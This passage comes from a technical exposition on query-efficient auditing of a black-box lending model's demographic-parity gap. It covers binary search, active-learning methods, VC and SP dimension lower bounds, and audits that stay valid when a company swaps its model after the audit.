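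The search has no failure probability, and its result stays valid if the lender later moves to any other cut-off that fits the answers. But both guarantees require that the lender really uses a cut-off. If it also refused everyone from certain postcodes, the auditor would not notice, because any sequence of answers in a binary search fits some cut-off. A random check can catch this. After a few more search steps to locate the cut-off closely, the auditor predicts the lender's decisions on 736 random applicants from each group. If every prediction is right, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rule is wrong about less than 0.5% of either group, which changes the gap by less than one percentage point. The check covers only the lender's model at the time of the audit.

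### The fewest queries that suffice

The auditor can do slightly better than binary search, which is designed to find t, because the audit only needs t − t². After the first query, the auditor can choose each applicant so as to halve the remaining range of the gap. If the lender approves the applicant at 0.5, the next query is at 0.146 rather than binary search's 0.25, because a cut-off of 0.146 would give a gap of 0.125. Four such steps shrink the range from 0.25 to 0.016, so five queries are enough in total. Four queries are too few, because they can divide the possible cut-offs into at most 16 intervals, and keeping the gap within a range of 0.02 on each interval takes 25.

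Yan and Zhang define this minimum for any finite model class. For a version space V,

Cost(V) = 0 if the μ-diameter of V is at most 2ε, and otherwise

Cost(V) = 1 + min over x of max over y of Cost(V[x, y]),

where V[x, y] contains the models in V that give answer y to query x. They describe the recursion as a game. The auditor picks an applicant, and an opponent picks the answer that will prolong the audit most. The opponent may give any answer that at least one remaining model would give. Cost(H) is the number of rounds when both play perfectly.

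The four applicants from the earlier table give a small example. The five possible income cut-offs, from approving nobody to approving everybody, have gaps of 0, ½, 0, ½ and 0. Let ε = 0.1, so that the auditor can stop only when all remaining models have the same gap. With one model left, the auditor needs no more queries. Two neighbouring cut-offs have different gaps, and one query tells them apart. With three neighbours, any useful query separates one from the other two. In the worst case the two remain, so the auditor needs two queries in total. Four neighbours can be split evenly, so the auditor again needs two. Five split at best into two and three, so for the full class the auditor needs three queries in the worst case. The auditor in the table needed only two because the answers happened to be favourable. If the class contains all 16 labellings, the auditor needs four queries in the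 worst case.

The auditor can also use the recursion to choose queries. At each step the auditor submits the applicant for whom the worst possible answer leaves the lowest remaining cost, and stops once the μ-diameter is at most 2ε. This never takes more than Cost(H) queries. No deterministic procedure can guarantee an error of at most ε with fewer queries, because the opponent could then choose answers that fit two models whose gaps differ by more than 2ε. The auditor would send the same queries to either model and report the same estimate, which would be wrong by more than ε for at least one of them.

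This argument applies to both direct and manipulation-proof estimation, so a deterministic auditor saves no queries by aiming only for direct estimation, which has the weaker guarantee. Direct estimation takes fewer queries only if the auditor makes random choices. In the earlier example, where every labelling was possible, 24 random queries were enough for direct estimation, but a deterministic auditor would have to query about half of group 1.

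The optimal procedure is impractical for large classes. Yan and Zhang prove that even approximating Cost(H) to within a factor of 0.3 · ln|H|, where |H| is the number of models, is intractable under a standard assumption of complexity theory. Their proof starts from set cover, the hard problem of choosing the fewest sets from a list that together contain every element. Each element becomes a model, and each set becomes an applicant whom the models in that set approve and all others refuse. They add one model that refuses everybody and whose gap differs from every other model's by more than 2ε. If an auditor receives only refusals, they can rule out the other models only by querying applicants whose sets cover all the elements. A good estimate of the audit's cost would therefore also give a good estimate of the size of the smallest cover.

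Even a method that runs in time polynomial in |H| would be too slow for ordinary classes. Linear rules on 20 features can label 1,000 applicants in about 7 × 10⁴¹ ways, assuming no special alignments among the applicants reduce the number.

### Asking only where the remaining models disagree

A much simpler rule avoids the recursion. The auditor goes through applicants in random order, skips everyone on whom all the remaining models agree, and queries the rest. This method is called CAL, after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, who published it in 1994. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) summarizes it as never requesting an answer that the auditor could deduce from earlier ones.

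With a cut-off model, the auditor only needs to query applicants who score between the highest refused score and the lowest approved score so far. Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and the cut-off is near the middle. To narrow the cut-off down to an interval of length 0.02, the auditor draws about 100 random applicants on average and queries about nine of them. Binary search takes six queries because it queries the midpoint of the remaining interval each time instead of a random point.

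The disagreement region is the set of applicants on whom at least two of the remaining models differ. How many queries CAL saves depends on how fast this region shrinks as the auditor learns, which the disagreement coefficient measures. For a model h and a radius s, consider all the models that differ from h on at most a share s of applicants. The coefficient θ(r) is the share of applicants on whom these models do not all agree, divided by s, at its largest over all h and all s ≥ r. For cut-offs on uniform scores, the models within s of a cut-off t have cut-offs between t − s and t + s. They disagree on a share 2s of applicants, so the coefficient is 2, as *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) also finds. Once all the remaining models differ from the true model on at most 1% of applicants, at most 2% of random applicants are worth querying.

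*Rates of convergence in active learning* (Hanneke, 2011) gives a coefficient between (π/4)√d and π√d for linear rules with d features, when the boundary passes through the centre of the data and applicants are spread evenly over a sphere. With 20 features, this is between 3.5 and 14. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) gives an upper bound on the coefficient of order √d · log(1/ε) for a wider family of distributions that includes the Gaussian.

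Yan and Zhang use the coefficient to bound the cost of the optimal procedure:

Cost(H) ≤ O( θ(ε) · ln|H| · ln(1/ε) ).

If the disagreement coefficient stays small, the number of queries depends on the tolerance ε almost only through a logarithm. Cost(H) is at most of order ln|H|/ε², because some fixed set of about that many applicants gives an accurate estimate for every model in the class. Querying applicants on whom the models disagree therefore helps most when the tolerance is small.

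Some simple classes have a large disagreement coefficient. Suppose a lender approves only scores within some band and refuses those above or below it. Compare a lender that approves nobody with all the lenders that approve a band containing a share r of applicants. Each of these differs from the first lender only on that share, but the band could be anywhere, so the disagreement region is the whole population and the coefficient is 1/r. An auditor who has seen only refusals therefore can't tell where to query next. *Activized Learning* (2011) notes that for many problems active learning is no better than passive learning in the worst case.

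The auditor needs fewer queries than someone who has to learn the model, because a narrow band hardly affects the gap. With the two score distributions from the start of this section and ε = 0.01, about 50 well-placed refusals are enough to conclude that the gap is within one percentage point of zero. This is ten times as many as for a cut-off, but far fewer than random sampling needs.

CAL is designed to learn the whole model, and an accurate copy of the model gives an accurate gap. Yan and Zhang show that if the copy differs from the audited model on a share α of the population, its gap is off by at most α/p, where p is the share of the smaller group. When the smaller group makes up 7% of applicants, an auditor who wants the gap to within one percentage point needs a copy that matches the model on all but 0.07% of all applicants. Learning the model this accurately often tells the auditor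 far more than they need to know, because models that make very different decisions can have the same gap.

### Guessing a model and checking the guess

Yan and Zhang also give a randomised procedure that concentrates on the gap and needs no recursion. In the cut-off example, if the auditor guesses that t = 0.5, the gap would be 0.25. To check this guess, the auditor submits applicants who score 0.36 and 0.64. If the lender refuses the first and approves the second, t is between these values and the gap is between 0.2304 and 0.25. The auditor reports 0.24 and stops. After two queries, the auditor knows the gap to within 0.01, although the cut-off could still be anywhere in a range 0.28 wide.

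In general, the procedure runs as follows:

1. A learning algorithm proposes a model ĥ based on all the answers so far.
2. The auditor builds a set T of inputs, which is empty at first. Among all models in the class that agree with ĥ on T, a computer finds the one with the largest gap and the one with the smallest.
3. If these gaps differ by more than 2ε, the auditor adds inputs on which at least one of the two models disagrees with ĥ, and repeats the search. This step uses no queries, because the auditor works with ĥ's predictions.
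4. Once the two gaps are within 2ε of each other, the auditor submits all of T to the audited model.
5. If every answer matches ĥ's prediction, the auditor reports the midpoint of the two gaps. Otherwise the learning algorithm receives the answers and proposes a new model.

A successful check also gives the manipulation-proof guarantee, since the gaps of all models that fit the answers lie between the two extreme gaps. A failed check gives the learning algorithm a mistake to correct. Some algorithms make at most M mistakes, whatever the inputs. The halving algorithm predicts by majority vote among the remaining models, so each mistake removes at least half of them, and M is at most log₂|H|.

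Choosing the smallest possible T in step 3 is again a set-cover problem. For every pair of models whose gaps differ by more than 2ε, T must contain an input on which at least one of the two disagrees with ĥ. There are too many pairs to list, so the auditor handles each one as the search finds it. Each input starts with a small weight and a randomly drawn threshold. When the search finds a new pair, the auditor repeatedly doubles the weights of all the inputs that would rule it out until those weights add up to more than 1. Any input whose weight has reached its threshold is added to T.

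For any guess, the smallest suitable T has at most Cost(H) inputs. To see why, imagine an opponent who always answers as ĥ would. The optimal procedure still finishes within Cost(H) queries, and those queries form a suitable T. Allowing for the approximation in step 3 and for up to M wrong guesses, the total number of queries is, with probability 1 − δ, at most of order

Cost(H) · M · log(|H|M/δ) · log|X|,

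where |X| is the number of possible inputs. These extra factors are only logarithmic in the size of the class, but they are large in practice. For linear rules on 1,000 applicants with 20 features and δ = 0.05, M is about 139, the first logarithm about 104 and the second about 7. Their product is around 100,000, a hundred times the number of applicants, so here the bound guarantees nothing that querying everybody would not. The case for the procedure on data of this size has to come from experiments.

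The procedure also needs a solver to find the models with extreme gaps. Yan and Zhang assume one that minimises errors on one set of labelled inputs while making none on another. To find the largest gap, the auditor labels everyone in group 1 "approve" and everyone in group 0 "refuse", and the solver fits these labels as closely as it can while matching ĥ on T. For many model classes this optimisation is hard, and practical solvers only approximate it. If the solver misses the true extremes, the auditor will underestimate the μ-diameter and stop too early.

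### Linear models and Gaussian groups

For one common type of model, a linear rule on d features, the auditor needs neither the list of models nor the solver if the features in each group follow a Gaussian distribution with known means and covariances. Yan and Zhang show how to find each group's approval rate in this case with one binary search per feature.

The auditor first rescales the features so that within the group they are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The rule stays linear. Let r be the distance from the centre of the group to the decision boundary. The approval rate is then Φ(r) if the model approves an applicant at the centre and Φ(−r) if it refuses, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Only r is unknown, and it follows from the points m₁, …, m_d where the boundary crosses the feature axes:

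1/r² = 1/m₁² + … + 1/m_d².

With two features and crossings at 1 and 2, for example, 1/r² = 1.25 and r is about 0.89. If the model approves the applicant at the centre, it approves about 81% of the group.

The auditor finds each crossing by changing one feature at a time and keeping the others at their means. Some crossings may be extremely far away, because a feature with almost no weight gives a boundary nearly parallel to its axis. Such crossings add almost nothing to the sum, so the auditor can ignore those beyond a distance β:

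1. Query the centre.
2. On each axis, query the two points at distance √(2d · ln(1/ε)) from the centre. If the two answers agree on every axis, the boundary is so far away that the approval rate is within ε of 0 or 1, and the auditor stops.
3. Otherwise, query the two points at distance β = 2d^(5/2) · (ln(1/ε))^(3/4) · (1/ε)^(1/2) on each axis, and drop the axes where the two answers agree.
4. On the remaining axes, find the crossing to within ε by binary search.

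To estimate the gap to within ε, the auditor does this for each group with half the tolerance. For 20 features and a tolerance of 0.01, each search takes at most 27 steps, and the whole audit takes at most 1,242 queries. The table compares this procedure with random sampling.

| Features | Tolerance for the gap | Binary searches, queries in total | Hoeffding, queries in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 1,002 | 738 |
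| 20 | 0.05 | 1,082 | 2,952 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 1,242 | 73,778 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 15,602 | 73,778 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 90,002 | 73,778 |

The number of searches grows with the number of features, d, but the tolerance, ε, has little effect on how many queries each search takes. The auditor should therefore search when there are few features and the tolerance is tight, and sample at random otherwise. The better method takes min(d, 1/ε²) queries, up to logarithmic factors. This matches a lower bound that Yan and Zhang prove for this setting.

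### Applicants who could not exist

The searches begin far from any real applicant. With 20 features and a tolerance of 0.01, β is about 177,000 standard deviations. If one feature is annual income with a standard deviation of 15,000 and no correlation with the others, the auditor has to submit one applicant who earns about 2.7 billion a year and another who loses as much. Many services would reject such a form. Others might cap the value or pass the form to a member of staff, and the auditor would then learn nothing about the linear rule from the answer.

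Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025) make a related objection in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, which studies how many queries it takes to learn a linear rule on Gaussian data. They point out that a learner can find rare decisions with few queries by choosing points extremely far from the centre, but that even a tiny amount of noise ruins this strategy. Almost no real applicants are that far out, so a model could behave arbitrarily there and still look linear on all ordinary data.

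An auditor could instead query only real applicants. For learning a general linear rule, Diakonikolas and colleagues show that this restriction removes nearly all the benefit of choosing queries. With m real records to choose from, the learner needs roughly d/(ε · log m) queries, compared with d/ε for random sampling, so a substantial improvement requires a number of records exponential in d. The hard cases are rules that approve a very small share p of people. The learner needs about 1/p queries to find the first approved applicant, and in high dimensions that applicant reveals little about where to find the next. These cases matter less to an auditor, because if both groups' approval rates are close to zero, the gap between them is also close to zero.

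Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, gives conditions under which real records can replace invented ones as queries. For linear rules, choosing queries from a large enough pool works as well as inventing them, up to logarithmic factors in the number of queries, if the data reach every region of the feature space and no hyperplane contains a positive share of them. Gaussian data satisfy both conditions. However, the pool may have to be enormous. Even for uniformly spread data, the number of records Sharma's method uses grows exponentially with the number of features. Data from ordinary application forms don't satisfy the conditions, because a single yes-or-no question, such as whether the applicant owns a home, puts everyone on one of two hyperplanes.

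An auditor can often compromise between the two. If the model approves one real applicant and refuses another, the auditor can find a point on the boundary by binary search along the line between them, using only feature values between theirs. With d features, d such points in general position determine a linear rule. This method lacks Yan and Zhang's guarantee of precision, because small errors in the points can cause a large error in the boundary. It also doesn't work for features that have no intermediate values.

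### Experiments on small budgets

Yan and Zhang tested the guess-and-check procedure on two data sets. They trained one logistic regression, a linear rule, on the COMPAS data, comparing white defendants with everyone else, and another on school students' performance, comparing girls with boys. They audited each model using guess-and-check, CAL and random sampling, with budgets of 20, 50, 80, 100 and 120 queries, and repeated each audit 50 times.

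The new procedure left the smallest μ-diameter at every budget on both data sets, as one would expect, because only it chooses queries to reduce the μ-diameter. CAL generally matched or beat random sampling. The diameters are approximate because the experiments replaced the exact solver with a penalty for disagreeing with the answers.

The results for estimation error were less clear. At most budgets one of the two active methods beat random sampling, but which one varied. To measure the error, Yan and Zhang drew 500 models at random from the version space and averaged the distance between their gaps and the true gap. They scored random sampling the same way, rather than by the error of the usual estimate, so the experiments don't show how many queries an auditor would save compared with an ordinary random audit. The experiments also gave the auditor the correct model class, since the audited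 models were linear. When the model class is unknown or too complex to search, Hartmann and colleagues use neural networks as stand-ins and keep an approximate version space.

Yan and Zhang left open whether an audit could be based on disagreement about the property itself rather than about individual decisions. Ajarra and Basu (2026) propose such an audit in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*. Their auditor submits one applicant from each group together and learns only the difference between the two decisions, which is +1, 0 or −1. The auditor queries a pair only if the remaining models disagree about this difference. In their test on COMPAS, the error in the gap was 0.00002, compared with 0.00005 for Yan and Zhang's method. Both errors are far below any tolerance an auditor would set, so the comparison is little help in choosing between the methods.

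Ajarra and Basu also want to protect the company's model, because an audit that relies on the model class can amount to copying it. For example, six queries reveal the lender's cut-off to within 0.016, and the searches along the axes locate a linear rule's whole boundary. Paired queries reveal less per answer, and they prove that choosing a small set of such queries that identifies the model is computationally hard in the worst case. The protection is limited, though, because an answer of +1 or −1 reveals both decisions, and if approval rates are 60% and 45%, about half of all random pairs get such an answer. Someone who knew the difference for every pair could work out every decision of any model that doesn't give all applicants the same decision.

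## How the VC dimension limits the savings from choosing queries

For a linear rule on 20 Gaussian features, binary searches do the work of tens of thousands of random queries with about a thousand. Yan and Zhang prove that no method can guarantee such savings once the model class is rich enough. Let d be the VC dimension of the class. For every method of auditing, adaptive or random, there are a population and a model in the class on which the method needs at least of order

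min(d, 1/ε²)

queries to estimate the gap to within ε. With a budget below a small fixed fraction of this number, the estimate is off by more than ε with a probability above 1/8.

Random sampling takes on the order of 1/ε² queries for any class. A method that chooses its queries can therefore use fewer on every population, by more than a constant factor, only if the VC dimension d is well below 1/ε².

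### Models made by tossing coins

The proof starts from d applicants whom the class shatters. Group 0 is one of these applicants, and group 1 is the other d − 1. The hard models all refuse the applicant in group 0, so each model's gap is the share of group 1 that it approves.

Now suppose that someone creates the model by tossing the same biased coin once for each applicant in group 1. The coin shows "approve" with probability either ½ + c or ½ − c, and the auditor doesn't know which. The class contains every labelling of the d applicants, so it contains every model that the tosses can produce.

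If c is slightly larger than ε and the group is very large, the two coins lead to gaps more than 2ε apart. An auditor who could estimate the gap to within ε could therefore tell which coin was used. But each answer is only weak evidence. With c = 0.01, the probability of approval is 51% with one coin and 49% with the other. An answer about one applicant gives no information about the others beyond this evidence about the coin. The remaining applicants all look alike, so it makes no difference which one the auditor asks about next.

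For ε = 0.01, the auditor needs about 6,800 answers to name the right coin 95% of the time. Estimating the approval rate of group 1 by random sampling takes 9,604 queries by the normal approximation, so even the best possible method would save less than a third of those queries.

The VC dimension matters when the group is small. In d − 1 tosses, the share of approvals typically differs from the coin's bias by about 1/(2√d), so a difference of ε between the coins can go undetected. Yan and Zhang therefore set c = 10 · max(ε, 1/√d). Telling such coins apart takes on the order of 1/c² answers, which is min(d, 1/ε²) up to a constant factor.

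Yan and Zhang make this exact with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how well data separate two hypotheses and adds up over successive answers. Each answer contributes at most 12c². (The paper has 3c² here, which is too small, but the larger figure gives the same result.) After 1/(24c²) queries, the divergence is at most ½. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event then differs by at most ½ between the two coins, so any rule for naming the coin is wrong at least a quarter of the time on average. Yan and Zhang subtract 1/16 for unlucky tosses that leave the approval rate far from the coin's bias. The auditor's average probability of failure over all the models the coins might produce is therefore at least 3/16, so it must be above 1/8 for at least one of them.

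### Small and large model classes

A linear rule on 20 features has d = 21, so group 1 has 20 people and each decision moves the gap by 5 percentage points. The theorem requires a larger d, but a direct argument covers this case. If a fair coin determines each decision and the auditor leaves out one person, the two gaps that remain possible are 5 points apart. Any estimate will then be off by more than one point at least half the time, so the auditor has to ask about all 20 people.

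A neural network with millions of weights has d of at least 10,000 if it can fit every labelling of some set of 10,000 applicants. For ε = 0.01, min(d, 1/ε²) is then at its maximum of 10,000, so adding weights does not increase it. Many over-parameterised networks easily meet this condition because they can memorise arbitrary labels.

The table gives the order of the lower bound for ε = 0.01. The last column shows how many people an auditor would have to draw at random, without repeats, from group 1 of the population in the proof. These counts use the normal approximation with 95% confidence.

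| Model class | d | min(d, 1/ε²) | Random queries to group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 20 features | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| Linear, 1,000 features | 1,001 | 1,001 | 906 |
| Network that can label 10,000 applicants freely | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,899 |
| Network that can label 1,000,000 applicants freely | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 9,513 |

Random sampling uses close to the minimum number of queries in every row, even for linear rules, because this population contains only d people. Adaptive methods save queries on populations much larger than d, such as the Gaussian groups for which binary searches work well. The lower bound is consistent with these savings, and perhaps with larger ones.

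A small VC dimension doesn't guarantee a large saving. The lender that approves only scores within some band has d = 2, but the auditor needed about 50 queries to establish that the lender's gap was close to zero. Whether a class is rich also depends on the tolerance. For a 5-point tolerance, 1/ε² is only 400, so the class of linear rules on 1,000 features has no guaranteed saving beyond a constant factor. For a tolerance of 0.1 points, 1/ε² is a million, so the same class is simple.

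### Why the queries should be random

The bound of min(d, 1/ε²) holds for auditors who make random choices. A deterministic auditor, who follows a fixed rule, can need far more queries. With a million applicants in group 1 and ε = 0.01, about 9,500 random queries are enough, but a deterministic auditor needs about 980,000 queries in the worst case.

The reason is the same as in the earlier example where 24 random queries were enough. As long as every answer is a refusal, a deterministic rule always queries the same applicants, and the model may approve all the others.

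Random selection works because the model cannot depend on the draw. In the theorem, the hard model may depend on the auditor's method but not on the auditor's random numbers. In practice, the company must fix its model before it can find out which applicants the auditor will submit. An auditor who reuses a published test set, or whose random numbers the company can predict, is in the same position as one with a fixed list.

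Random selection does not help against the coin-toss models, however, because the tosses have already mixed approvals and refusals evenly through the group. The proof first fixes the auditor's random numbers, which makes the method deterministic, and shows that it then fails on average over the coin-toss models. This is true for every choice of random numbers, so the randomised method also fails on average.

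### What the theorem leaves open for ordinary data

Yan and Zhang's theorem concerns the worst population for the class, and other populations can be much easier. A class may have a large VC dimension because of applicants who hardly affect the gap. Suppose a lender applies a cut-off to the scores of complete applications and decides incomplete ones arbitrarily. If a million different incomplete forms are possible, d is at least a million. But if only 0.1% of the forms in each group are incomplete, the decisions on them change the gap by at most 0.1 percentage points. With the score distributions of the earlier cut-off example, six steps of binary search on complete applications still determine the gap to within one percentage point.

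Linear rules can be hard to audit even when the data follow a simple distribution. In a second proof, Yan and Zhang draw one group's features from a standard Gaussian distribution and put everyone in the other group at its centre. The model approves an applicant if the weighted sum of the features is at least 1. Each weight is random, with a variance of either (1 + c)/d or (1 − c)/d, where d is now the number of features. The approval rate is zero in the group at the centre and near 16% in the Gaussian group, slightly above 16% with the larger variance and slightly below with the smaller.

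To estimate the gap, the auditor must determine which variance produced the weights. Even if the model returned the weighted sum instead of a decision, each query would reveal at most one new random number with that variance, and telling the variances apart takes on the order of 1/c² such numbers. The only other way is to learn all d weights. The auditor therefore again needs at least on the order of min(d, 1/ε²) queries.

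For networks and boosted trees, the coin-toss argument also works on real data, provided that the class can fit every labelling of the people in question. But the model it assumes is unrealistic, because no lender decides by tossing a coin for each applicant, and a trained network usually treats similar applicants alike.

To save queries this way, an auditor has to assume such regularity, for instance that applicants with nearly the same income and debts get the same decision. This assumption removes the coin-toss models from the class, but the result is only as reliable as the assumption. Stratified sampling by income is safer, because its estimate stays valid even if decisions don't vary with income.

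### The figure of 1,600

Yan and Zhang's theorem requires d ≥ 1,600 and ε ≤ 1/40 because their inequality for the divergence holds when both coins have a bias between ¼ and ¾. This limits c to at most ¼, and since c = 10 · max(ε, 1/√d), ε can be at most 1/40 and d must be at least 40² = 1,600. Yan and Zhang did not observe that model classes above a VC dimension of 1,600 are highly manipulable under random audits, meaning that a wide range of gaps remains possible after the audit, although Godinot and colleagues cite the theorem as such an observation.

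At this threshold the theorem rules out very little. It excludes budgets of up to 1/(24c²) queries, which equals min(d, 1/ε²)/2,400. For d = 1,600 and ε = 1/40 this is two thirds of a query, so the theorem implies only that an auditor who asks nothing may be wrong. For ε = 0.01 and a class of unlimited capacity, it excludes budgets of up to four queries. The theorem is useful for showing how the minimum number of queries grows with d and 1/ε², but the figure of 6,800 queries for coins of 49% and 51% is a better guide to how large that minimum is. In the proof for Gaussian features, different constants give the condition d ≥ 6,400, but linear rules don't become hard to audit at 6,400 features either.

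The theorem is also about direct estimation, whereas manipulability depends on the μ-diameter. In the population from the proof, the μ-diameter is the share of group 1 that the auditor hasn't queried. After 100 queries it is 0.5 for d = 201, 0.9 for d = 1,001 and 0.94 for d = 1,601, with no jump at 1,600. Godinot and colleagues measure capacity by Rademacher complexity in their own experiments, which don't depend on the figure of 1,600.

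### Announced updates and the SP dimension

The VC dimension counts every labelling separately, although many labellings have the same gap. *On the Hardness of Auditing Model Properties Under Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a smaller measure, the SP dimension. SP stands for statistical parity, another name for demographic parity.

They use it for a different kind of audit. A company plans to replace its model and announces the new one's class, for example random forests (collections of decision trees that vote). The auditor receives a random sample of applications with the current model's decisions, but doesn't know what type of model made them. The auditor has to return a model from the announced class whose gap is within ε of the current model's, or that comes within ε of the best match if the class contains no exact one. In a stricter version, the auditor has to find all the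 matching models, so that the company can choose among them.

The main example in the preprint of this work, *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, is a linear rule on gender and age. On a chart with these two axes, people of the same gender are all on one straight line. Linear rules cannot shatter three points on a line, so three people whom the class shatters must include both genders. With two women of different ages and one man, all eight labellings are possible:

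| Women approved | Man approved | Number of labellings | Women's rate minus men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | no | 2 | ½ |
| 2 | no | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | yes | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | yes | 2 | −½ |
| 2 | yes | 1 | 0 |

The eight labellings have only five different gaps. Ajarra and Basu define the SP dimension by counting patterns of this kind. For n₀ applicants in one group and n₁ in the other, with n = n₀ + n₁, the class "SP-shatters" the set if it produces

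2^n + n − 2^n₀ − 2^n₁

patterns. The SP dimension is the base-2 logarithm of the largest number of patterns on such a set. In the example the formula gives 8 + 3 − 4 − 2 = 5 patterns, and log₂ 5 is about 2.3, compared with a VC dimension of 3.

The formula doesn't generally give the number of possible gaps. With one applicant in each group, three gaps are possible (−1, 0 and 1), but the formula gives 2. With two in each group, five are possible, but the formula gives 12. The SP dimension's advantage over the VC dimension also quickly becomes negligible. For a linear rule on 20 features, with the 21 shattered applicants split into groups of 10 and 11, the SP dimension is 20.998 instead of 21.

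Ajarra and Basu give a lower bound of order SP/ε² on the number of labelled applications, where SP is the SP dimension of the announced class. If a share α of the sample comes from one group, their method needs at most of order

32 / (α(1 − α)ε²) · max{ ln(2/δ), 2 · SP · ln(32e/ε²) }

applications. For 20 features, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and groups of equal size, the lower bound is of order 210,000. The upper bound is about 735 million if one takes the printed constants literally.

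These bounds apply to an auditor who has to return a model. Estimating only the gap still takes on the order of 1/ε² queries, whatever the current or announced class. Ajarra and Basu state that classes of infinite VC dimension are not auditable in their sense, but an auditor can estimate the gap of a model from such a class with the usual random sample.

Their experiments fit this. They replaced a logistic regression with either a small neural network or a random forest, and used 1,000 labelled samples. The error in the gap was 2.3 percentage points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 on the student data for both replacement classes. Errors of this size are normal for random samples of 1,000.

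Even an auditor who has to return a model may not need more queries for a richer class. The auditor can first estimate the current model's gap to within ε/2, which takes 5,903 queries per group for a 5-point tolerance, and then compute the gaps of the announced models and return the one closest to the estimate. The second step requires applications from both groups, but not the current model's decisions on them. If unlabelled applications are plentiful, as Yan and Zhang assume, a richer class adds computing time but no queries.

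A rich class can make a match easier to find. Suppose the class contains every labelling, incomes vary finely, and the audited model's approval rate is 15 points higher in group 1 than in group 0. A model that refuses all of group 0 and approves the 15% of group 1 with the lowest incomes has the same gap. This would be an unreasonable lending rule, but it satisfies the definition. On the order of 1/ε² labelled applications are enough to find it, however large the SP dimension, because the auditor only has to place one income cut-off.

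The proof of the lower bound also has a gap. It relies on a lemma in the preprint that a shattered set of the largest possible size, d, always includes members of both groups. Ajarra and Basu argue that if all d applicants belonged to one group, adding an applicant from the other group would give a shattered set of d + 1, which is impossible. This assumes that the class can combine each labelling of the d applicants with either decision on the added applicant, which nothing guarantees.

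Yan and Zhang's example with a single applicant in group 0, whom every model refuses, is a counterexample. The class of models in that example has a VC dimension equal to the size of group 1, and the only shattered set of that size is group 1 itself. A more ordinary counterexample is the class of linear rules on income and debt that ignore gender. This class has VC dimension 3, and it shatters any three women whose incomes and debts form a triangle when plotted.

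The lemma does hold for the rule on gender and age, and for other linear rules that use group membership as a feature. The proof of the lower bound needs a shattered applicant from each group, so it doesn't cover classes that violate the lemma. An auditor who has to compare the models in an announced class can instead use the VC dimension to bound how many unlabelled applications are enough to estimate all the models' gaps at once, as it did for infinite families of groups.

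## Keeping the audit result valid if the model is later changed

An audit describes the model that answered the auditor's queries. The company may replace that model a week later, and by then it knows what the auditor asked. Meta reportedly used such knowledge when Japanese regulators looked for scams in its searchable library of the advertisements on its platforms. It tracked their search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what it found, according to a 2025 Reuters report cited in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026). The regulators' searches then looked clean, although Meta had not started to filter scams systematically.

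Manipulation-proof estimation guards against this selective repair because the auditor's estimate must hold for every model in the class that gives the same answers to the audit queries. For small model classes, an ordinary random audit already meets this condition.

### When a random audit is enough

Suppose a lender uses a scorecard with ten entries, such as points for owning a home or missing a payment. Each entry can take 32 values, so there are 32¹⁰ = 2⁵⁰ possible scorecards. The auditor queries the scorecard on n random applicants. Afterwards the lender switches to another scorecard that gives the same answers for those n applicants.

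If an alternative scorecard disagrees with the audited one on more than a share r of applicants, each random query has a chance above r of revealing a disagreement and ruling the alternative out. The probability that it matches the audited scorecard on all n queries is therefore below (1 − r)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−rn). The lender picks its replacement after seeing the queries, so the auditor has to rule out all such alternatives at once. The chance that at least one of them matches on every query is at most |H| · e^(−rn), where |H| is the number of models in the class.

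A disagreement on a share r of the population moves the gap by at most r/p, where p is the smaller group's share. To keep the gap within ε, the auditor therefore sets r = pε, which gives

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (pε).

For the scorecard, with p = 0.3 and ε = δ = 0.05, this is about 2,500 queries. The auditor then uses unlabelled applications to find the largest and smallest gaps among the remaining scorecards and reports their midpoint.

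Drawing equal numbers from the two groups takes fewer queries. If an alternative model disagrees with the audited model on a share a₁ of group 1 and a₀ of group 0, its gap differs from the audited model's by at most a₁ + a₀. It matches the audited model on all n queries per group with probability at most e^(−n(a₁ + a₀)). The auditor therefore needs (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε queries per group, whatever the size of the smaller group. The table gives combined totals for the two groups, with δ = 0.05.

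| Model class | Number of models | Queries for ε = 0.05 | Queries for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard with ten entries | 2⁵⁰ | 1,508 | 7,532 |
| Linear rule on ten features, 22,268 applicants | about 1.6 × 10³⁷ | 3,548 | 17,740 |
| Network with a million 8-bit weights | at most 2^8,000,000 | 222 million | 1.1 billion |
| Direct estimation by Hoeffding, any class | – | 2,952 | 73,778 |

(Linear rules have infinitely many possible weights, but they can label a fixed list of applicants in only finitely many ways.)

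For the scorecard, the stronger guarantee takes about half as many queries as direct estimation because the auditor uses the model class, which direct estimation ignores. A single disagreement in the sample eliminates an alternative, so the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. Godinot and colleagues list on the order of ln|H|/ε² queries for random sampling, but ln|H|/ε is enough if the model always gives the same answer to the same input.

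The network's bound far exceeds any practical query budget. If the auditor sampled from the whole population, with 30% in the smaller group, the bound would be about 370 million queries. These figures are upper limits, and fewer queries might be enough because many settings of the weights produce identical decisions, but an auditor can't show this by counting weights.

### The same guarantee from Rademacher complexity

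Rademacher complexity gives a similar bound without counting models. The auditor again draws n applicants from each group and computes the observed gap.

1. All models in the version space would have given the same answers, so they share one observed gap. The auditor's error for any of them is at most the largest difference, over the whole class, between a model's observed gap and its true gap.
2. Replacing one applicant in the sample changes an observed gap by at most 1/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to maxima of this kind, the largest difference exceeds its own average by more than √(ln(2/δ)/n) with a probability of at most δ/2. The calculation covers overestimates and underestimates separately, which uses up the full δ.
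3. To bound the average, imagine a second sample drawn in the same way. Each applicant and their counterpart in the second sample are interchangeable, so a coin toss can decide which of them belongs to which sample. The average then depends on how well the class can match coin tosses, and it is at most 2R(H).

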